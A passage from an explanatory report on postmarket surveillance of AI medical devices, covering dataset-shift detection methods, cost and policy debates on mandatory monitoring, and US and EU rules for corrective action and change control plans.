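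A recall in the first year is more likely to reflect a fault the device had from the start than a slow change in its patients. It could also reflect a shift present from the first day, if the clinics that bought the device differed from the validation sites. Lee and colleagues point to a lack of clinical testing before sale, which would make both problems more likely. The study can't show how often devices decline later, because manufacturers recall a device only after somebody finds a problem. If nobody measures sensitivity, a device can lose accuracy for years without a recall.

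Event reports are even less informative. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports in the FDA's public database for AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023, nearly all of them about fewer than five products. The other devices may have few reports because they rarely fail or because their failures go unnoticed or unreported, and the database can't show which. Babic and colleagues also point out that its categories suit physical devices and that it has no good way to record problems such as concept drift or covariate shift.

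Many reports contain too little detail to show whether AI was involved. In *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024) reviewed 429 reports on AI devices. They judged that 108 (25%) might be related to the AI and that 148 (34%) lacked the information to decide. Investigating a shift requires at least the software version, the scanner and the kind of patient, and a narrative about one event often omits all three.

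Researchers compared the answers of the pulmonary embolism device in Atlanta with radiologists' reports on tens of thousands of scans, and found a gap between its measured sensitivity and the figure from its clearance. An event report about a single missed clot could not have revealed this gap or shown that labelling errors might explain some of it.

### Where the 9% figure comes from

Dolin and colleagues, who argue that monitoring should be standard, write that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools include a plan for surveillance after deployment. Their source, *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), examined the FDA's public summaries of 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023. Its finding was narrower than a count of surveillance plans, since it reported that 9.0% of the summaries, or about 62,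 contained a prospective study for postmarket surveillance.

A prospective study is only one kind of surveillance, so a manufacturer could plan to test its device's outputs every week and still be counted among the 91% without one. The summaries also focus on the evidence for authorising a device and often omit what the manufacturer will do later. On the other hand, a study described in a summary may never have been completed.

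A hospital therefore usually can't find out from the FDA's public documents whether a manufacturer will check the device's accuracy in use. The figure doesn't mean that 91% of manufacturers have no surveillance plan, because all of them must at least handle complaints and report serious events. The same review found that only 3.6% of the summaries reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the validation studies, so a hospital often can't compare those patients with its own either.

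### Should monitoring for shift be compulsory?

Dolin and colleagues argue for a general standard. Any device can encounter a shift, and its manufacturer may not be able to predict where. Voluntary monitoring also discourages companies from looking for problems. A company that checks its device carefully will find more problems, which it must then report and pay to fix. A competitor that doesn't check will have a cleaner record, which hospitals may take as a sign that its device is safer. Requiring both companies to monitor their devices would remove the competitor's advantage.

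AdvaMed would rely on manufacturers' existing quality systems rather than a separate framework for AI, which could duplicate this work. Existing rules allow manufacturers to add shift tests to their surveillance but do not require them to. AdvaMed's argument would be stronger if the FDA checked during inspections whether AI manufacturers measure their devices' performance in use, because complaints alone are unlikely to reveal a gradual loss of sensitivity.

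Another manufacturers' association proposed exempting locked models, which would leave out devices such as the retinopathy tools. Locking a model removes one source of change, so a regulator might reasonably ask for less frequent checks of the software itself. But locking doesn't affect how often the patients or the images change.

Regulators generally favour basing monitoring on risk. The EU already requires surveillance in proportion to a device's risk class, and the FDA has raised the same idea for generative devices. This would direct expensive labels to the devices that could do the most harm. However, risk class mainly reflects how serious an error would be, not how likely a shift is or whether anyone would notice it. A triage tool for brain haemorrhage may belong to a higher class than a retinopathy tool, but a radiologist reads every scan the triage tool processes. The retinopathy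 tool may assess photographs that no clinician reviews, taken with dozens of types of camera. Regulators would do better to base monitoring requirements on all three factors: the severity of an error, the likelihood of a shift and the chance that someone would notice it.

A third approach is to require monitoring in exchange for easier access to the market. The EESC's *Targeted revision of the EU rules for medical devices*, an opinion from the EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups, calls for stronger surveillance to compensate for more flexible rules before sale. The FDA's question about generative devices is similar. The exchange is fair to patients only if the monitoring has a stated detection rate and someone checks that it happens. Otherwise the manufacturer reaches the market sooner while patients have only a promise of later evidence.

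The options also differ greatly in price. If expert labeling costs $10 a case, a check of 1,820 cases costs $18,200. The sample needed for a given detection rate doesn't shrink much for a small clinic, so one check a year costs about 36 cents a patient at a hospital that screens 50,000 patients a year and $9.10 a patient at a clinic that screens 2,000. The clinic would also need labels for nearly all its patients. Once the software is in place, testing the device's output scores costs very little at either site.

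A monitoring duty for all manufacturers would be more realistic if it had two levels. Regulators could require every manufacturer to test outputs at every site that supplies them, and require labelled samples only for devices whose outputs have serious consequences and aren't checked by a specialist. Small clinics with similar cameras and patients could share a labelled sample, though this would hide a problem at just one of them. Frequent testing at many sites would also need a limit on false alarms.

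The American Hospital Association would probably prefer that the law put the cost on manufacturers. If it does, manufacturers will probably pass some of the cost on in the price. A flat fee per site would burden small clinics most, while a fee per patient would spread the cost more evenly. Large companies could also absorb a fixed cost more easily than small ones, so a strict mandate might reduce the number of devices on the market.

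Public money can pay for part of the work, as in the FDA's contract with ECRI. Public funding is easiest to justify for resources that many companies and hospitals can use, such as shared reference images or independent labels. If taxpayers also paid for routine checks of each commercial device, manufacturers would have less reason to build devices that are cheap to monitor.

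## What a manufacturer may do once a shift is found

Testing for shift protects patients only if someone acts on the alarms. In the European Union, the manufacturer handles an alarm through its quality management system, the written procedures it must follow to build and maintain the device. These procedures must include corrective action, which removes the cause of a problem that has occurred, and preventive action, which removes the cause of one that might occur.

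### One alarm, from alert to record

Suppose a clinic's retinopathy tool, which has the error rates of Google's, has always flagged about 13.7% of the photographs but now flags 20%, and MUKS raises an alarm. As in the earlier example of black box shift estimation, referable disease may have risen from 7.8% of patients to 14.7%, or a failing camera may have lowered the tool's specificity from 93.4% to 86.6%. The alarm looks the same either way, so the manufacturer needs more data at every later step:

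| Step | Question | Data the alarm did not supply |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Is the alarm real? | A second batch of cases, and records of software versions and image transfers |
| Search for the cause | What has changed? | Image headers, camera repair dates, patients' ages, what the staff noticed |
| Benefit-risk analysis | Does the change harm patients? | Correct grades for a sample of the clinic's photographs |
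| Decision | What would help? | Evidence that the remedy works on this clinic's cases |
| Notice | Who has to know? | Whether anyone came to serious harm or could have, and which other clinics have the same problem |
| Record | Did the action work? | New cases collected after the action |

The manufacturer can easily start by repeating the test with fresh photographs from both the clinic and the reference set. At a false alarm rate of 5%, two independent tests both raise a false alarm only once in 400 times.

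The benefit-risk analysis costs more. Koch and colleagues point out that it depends on realistic estimates of performance, because the harm from errors adds up over all patients and can exceed the level that the manufacturer accepted at validation. For every 1,000 patients, the two explanations have very different consequences:

| | Before the alarm | More disease | Failing camera |
|---|---|---|---|
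| Patients with referable disease | 78 | 147 | 78 |
| Diseased patients missed | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Healthy patients referred | 61 | 56 | 124 |

About 114 randomly chosen patients, with one graded photograph each, would be enough to detect this fall in specificity 80% of the time, because most patients are healthy. The last column also assumes that the camera has not changed sensitivity, and checking that would take many more labels.

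If disease has become more common, the tool works as well as before and the clinic needs more specialist appointments. If the camera is failing, the clinic can repair it. The manufacturer can also warn other clinics about that camera model, ask an ophthalmologist to check flagged photographs, or suspend the tool at the site. All of these steps are faster than retraining the tool.

Article 83 of Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation, requires a manufacturer that finds a need for corrective or preventive action, however minor, to take it and to inform the national authorities concerned and, where applicable, its notified body. Article 87 sets stricter rules for a "field safety corrective action", which prevents or reduces the risk of a serious incident with devices already on the market. The manufacturer must normally report such an action before taking it, and must also send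 users a notice. Correcting a shift that causes unnecessary referrals would probably not count as such an action, but correcting one that causes missed proliferative disease could. The Commission's pending revision of the regulation would extend the deadline for reporting certain serious incidents from 15 days to 30, according to RAPS's *EU Commission proposes major reforms to MDR*.

The manufacturer has to record its response and check that it worked. After a camera repair, the share of flagged photographs should return to about 13.7%, and a small graded sample should show that specificity has recovered. If the manufacturer decides to do nothing, it should record why, because the same alarm may come back.

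### Why many alarms need no change to the device

An alarm can have a harmless cause, such as a rise in disease or a better camera. Some changes are also temporary. For example, a winter outbreak may end before the manufacturer has collected the labels to retrain for it.

Validation results are sometimes enough to decide whether a shift requires action. In the 2024 retinal study, the grading network's sensitivity was 66% both overall and for Latin American patients, but lower for White patients. A manufacturer could therefore close an alarm caused by a larger share of Latin American patients, but would have to act on one caused by a larger share of White patients. It could make these decisions without new labels if it could assume that the network still performs in each group as it did at validation.

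An unnecessary update can also do harm, since a network that improves at one hospital may become worse at another.

### Telling more disease from a worse camera

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, offer a way to choose between the clinic's two explanations without grading any of its photographs. The manufacturer needs images and device scores from both P and Q, task labels for P, and an encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers called features. The researchers' preferred encoder had learned from ordinary photographs without labels, so a manufacturer doesn't have to train one on medical images. The procedure has four steps:

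1. Run MUKS on the device's scores and an MMD test on the features. With C classes this gives C + 1 p-values, to which the Bonferroni correction applies. Continue only if there is a shift.
2. Estimate how common each answer is in the clinic, assuming for the moment that nothing else has changed.
3. Resample the labelled reference set so that each answer is as common there as in the estimate.
4. Compare the features again. If they no longer differ significantly, only the disease frequency has changed. If they still differ, the images have changed, and the manufacturer compares the scores again. If the scores differed before the resampling and now match, both things have changed. Otherwise only the images have.

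The second step looks for weights wᵢ = Q(Y = i)/P(Y = i) that make the two sides of this equation as close as possible for every answer i:

P(Y = i) = (1/m) Σ [p(i | x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(j | x)]

Here p(i | x) is the device's score for answer i, and the outer sum runs over the m images from the clinic. If the device were always certain and always right, the equation would reduce to a division. For example, if 10% of reference patients and 20% of clinic patients were ill, the weight for illness would be 2, because 0.20/2 = 0.10.

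The procedure needs both tests because each misses changes that the other detects. On 1,000 Spanish chest X-rays, the feature test detected every change in scanner or in patients' sex, but only 65% of changes in how common pneumonia was. The score test was better at detecting changes in how common pneumonia was, but averaged 60% over all three kinds of change. Together, the tests detected nearly all the changes.

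Roschewitz and colleagues simulated shifts in the Spanish X-rays, in American mammograms from six scanners, and in retinal photographs from the United States, India and France. They drew 200 random samples for each shift. In the version published in 2025, with 500 images per sample (250 examinations for mammograms), they correctly identified 91% of changes in disease frequency, 87% of changes in the images and 75% of mixed changes. Some of the changes in disease frequency were very large. Pneumonia, for example, rose from 4% of the X-rays to 20% or 30%, and a rise to 6% would probably be much harder to identify.

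The conclusion that only the disease frequency has changed also depends on a test finding no difference in the features. If the batch is small, the test may have missed a difference.

The failing camera could cause a different error, because the second step would again wrongly estimate referable disease at 14.7%. After resampling, the tool would flag 20% of both groups. The features would still differ, so the manufacturer would correctly conclude that the images had changed. But if the scores also matched in other respects, the manufacturer would also wrongly conclude that disease had become more common.

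The procedure can't distinguish a new scanner from a new mix of patients, since both change the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding data on scanners and patients to distinguish the two. Like every method that doesn't use target labels, the procedure also misses pure concept drift.

### Why the two causes need different remedies

When only the disease frequency has changed, the manufacturer can correct the scores without retraining:

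corrected score for i = wᵢ p(i | x) / Σⱼ wⱼ p(j | x)

Correcting for a referable disease rate of 14.7% instead of 7.8% raises a score of 0.40 to 0.58. If the tool flags photographs that score above 0.5, it now flags this one. The correction is right if disease has become more common, because the patient is then more likely to be ill. If the camera caused the shift, the correction sends even more healthy people to a specialist.

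If the images have changed, the clinic can repair the camera, or the manufacturer can process the photographs to look like those from the cameras used in validation. The manufacturer can also fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training on new cases. Processing the photographs would not address a real rise in disease. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the wrong remedy may at best have no effect and at worst severely damage the device's performance.

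### Updating a model in seven Toronto hospitals

Subasri and colleagues, whose detector found a shift during the first wave of COVID-19, also studied which shifts did harm and whether updating the network helped. Every 24 hours, their network used 91 items from each patient's record, such as laboratory results, to predict the patient's risk of death. For the updating experiment, the researchers trained the network on records from 2010 to 2018 and tested it on records from 2019 and 2020.

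The detector needed no labels, but the researchers had to know which patients had died to find out whether a shift was harmful. Two hospitals' switch to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that indicates heart damage, caused no detectable shift. At another hospital, changes in how often doctors ordered two other blood tests caused shifts, and the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. Moving a network from community hospitals to academic ones lowered the AUROC for patients aged 65 or over by 0.05.

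The researchers then simulated daily monitoring from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating the network after an alarm worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule. The best results came from testing 1,000 hospital stays at a time, requiring a p-value below 0.01, and updating at 120-day intervals with records from the previous 60 days. The 60 days allowed for delays in obtaining and reporting outcomes. Longer training made the network overfit the recent cases and lose some of what it had learned from earlier ones.

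The paper reports that the updated network's AUROC was 0.44 higher than the locked network's during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the locked network's AUROC could have been at most 0.56, little better than guessing. But it was between 0.75 and 0.87 in the five disease groups for which the researchers describe its performance. The finding that updating helped is therefore more trustworthy than the reported size of the gain. The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings on the same months in which they measured the gain, which would make updating look better than it is.

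Training on data from all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by about 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals, but the more community hospital data the researchers used for fine-tuning, the worse the network did at academic hospitals. A manufacturer might therefore want a separate version for each type of hospital, and would then have to validate and monitor both.

The Toronto team could retrain cheaply because hospital records show which patients died. The maker of a retinopathy tool would have to pay specialists to grade photographs from the new camera for both training and testing, and the two sets would have to come from different patients.

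### Permission to change the device in the United States

Retraining a network changes the device, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that changes after sale generally require a new submission to the FDA. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found that the median time from submission to clearance by the usual route was 151 days in 2024. If the clinic with the failing camera screened 20 patients each working day, it would make about 135 additional unnecessary referrals in that time.

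A manufacturer can avoid this wait with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. In 2022, Congress clarified the agency's authority to authorise such plans. The FDA updated its guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), two lawyers who summarised the updated version, stress that the manufacturer must make the changes exactly as the plan describes.

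An FDA official set out the required contents at an advisory committee meeting, recorded in the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024). The right-hand column shows how an imaginary plan for new cameras might meet them:

| Part of the plan | What it should specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each change, whether it is automatic or manual, and whether it applies everywhere or only at some sites | Manual retraining for new camera models, released to all clinics |
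| Protocol: data | How the manufacturer ensures data quality and determines the correct answers | Three ophthalmologists grade each photograph |
| Protocol: retraining | The aim and the method | Restore specificity on the new camera by fine-tuning the last layers |
| Protocol: testing | Measures, statistical analysis and targets | Sensitivity and specificity above fixed minimums on both old and new cameras |
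| Protocol: release | When and how updates happen, and how users learn of them | A notice to each clinic before the update |
| Impact assessment | Benefits, risks and how the manufacturer limits the risks | The new version might become worse on old cameras, so the test includes them |

In practice, the third test requirement is a supply of labelled cases from the new cameras, because a manufacturer can't show that it has met the targets without them. A manufacturer with a plan avoids the second submission but still needs those labelled cases.

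*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how Fibresolve, a tool that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. No patient could appear in both the training and test data, and the developers had to confirm that the new version was not inferior to the old one in subgroups.

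The modifications must keep the device within its intended use, and each must be specific enough for the manufacturer to test. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan is not blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model. A plan is therefore most useful for predictable shifts, such as new cameras. A manufacturer whose plan covered only those shifts would need a new submission to retrain the model if the definition of referable disease changed.

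Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found one for 43 of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 83% of the plans had a publicly reported modification protocol, so hospitals can't always learn how the manufacturer will test an update. Almarie and colleagues counted 28 plans among 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%). The two teams probably counted differently, because if both counts were right, only 15 of the other 626 devices in the three-year period would have had a plan. On either count, most manufacturers would need a new submission for a significant retraining.

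### Permission to change the device in the European Union

The EU's device regulation has no equivalent plan. For class III devices and some class IIb implants, the notified body must approve any change that could affect safety or performance. For most other devices that the notified body certifies, the manufacturer must inform it of planned substantial changes to the quality system or the range of devices covered. How these rules apply to a retrained network depends largely on the notified body's procedures and its contract with the manufacturer. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the EU's guidance on significant changes covers only devices with certificates from before the current regulation.

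The AI Act comes closer to the American approach. Under Article 43, a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, but changes to a learning system don't count as one if the manufacturer defined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no EU law yet provides an equivalent to the American plan.

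Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) explains that the Commission's proposed revision of the device regulation would require notified bodies to separate changes that need approval from those that need only notice and those that need neither. Notified bodies could also agree a change control plan with the manufacturer. MedTech Europe strongly supports simpler change control. However, Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 Proposal to Simplify the Medical and In Vitro Diagnostic* (2025) warns that notified bodies would first have to rewrite their procedures and contracts, so manufacturers might wait some time for any relief.

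### Restarting the monitor after an update

Retraining a device on photographs from a new camera changes P, so the old reference set no longer represents it and the alarm thresholds based on that set may be wrong. Each method of monitoring needs something different:

| Monitor | What the manufacturer must rebuild | New labels needed? |
|---|---|---|
| MUKS | The reference scores, by running the reference images through the new version | No |
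| C2ST | The domain classifier, if the reference images have changed | No |
| Control chart of flagged patients | The normal mean and standard deviation, from a new baseline period | No, but somebody must check accuracy during that period |
| Black box shift estimation | The confusion matrix | Yes, for any cases added to the reference set |
| Confidence-based estimation | The calibration of the new scores | Yes, for any cases added to the reference set |

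The new reference images should come from the new version's validation data, not its training data. The manufacturer also has to decide how many should come from each camera. If one clinic in a hundred has the new camera and 1% of the reference images come from it, C2ST will keep raising alarms at that clinic, because all of the clinic's photographs come from that camera. A separate reference set for the new camera would avoid this.

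As with MMC+, somebody has to check the device on recent labelled cases before the manufacturer replaces the reference set. If the manufacturer adopted the failing camera's photographs as its new reference, MUKS would detect no difference, and the clinic would keep referring twice as many healthy patients.

Clinics may install an update on different days, so the manufacturer has to record which version graded each photograph. Otherwise a control chart would mix the scores of two networks. Running both versions on the same photographs for a while helps to measure the effect of the update and saves labels. If a tool only separates referable disease from the rest, and the two versions disagree on 100 of 2,000 photographs, experts need to grade only those 100 to tell which version is more accurate on the batch, because where the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong. Those 100 labels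 show how much the versions differ in accuracy, but not how accurate either one is.

The standard for acceptable performance should stay fixed when the reference set changes. If each new version may be two percentage points less sensitive than the last, five updates can lower sensitivity by ten points without breaking the rule. AEGIS, a system Afdideh and colleagues developed for deciding whether to release updates, avoids this by comparing each new version with fixed results on an unchanging test set. In their sepsis example, the first version had a sensitivity of 72.3% and a later one had 70.2%. The later version was above the 66% minimum, but its sensitivity was 2.1 points below the first version's and the limit was 1.5, so the system sent it for clinical review.

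AEGIS also evaluates the version already in use separately from its proposed replacement. In one simulated round, the system approved a new version and raised an alarm about the old one, which had failed on 100 artificially distorted records. The fixed test set contained no such distortion, so the approval did not show that the new version would have handled those records better. A manufacturer that retrains because of a new camera needs two labelled test sets, a fixed one to detect worse performance on earlier cases and a recent one from the clinics where the shift occurred.
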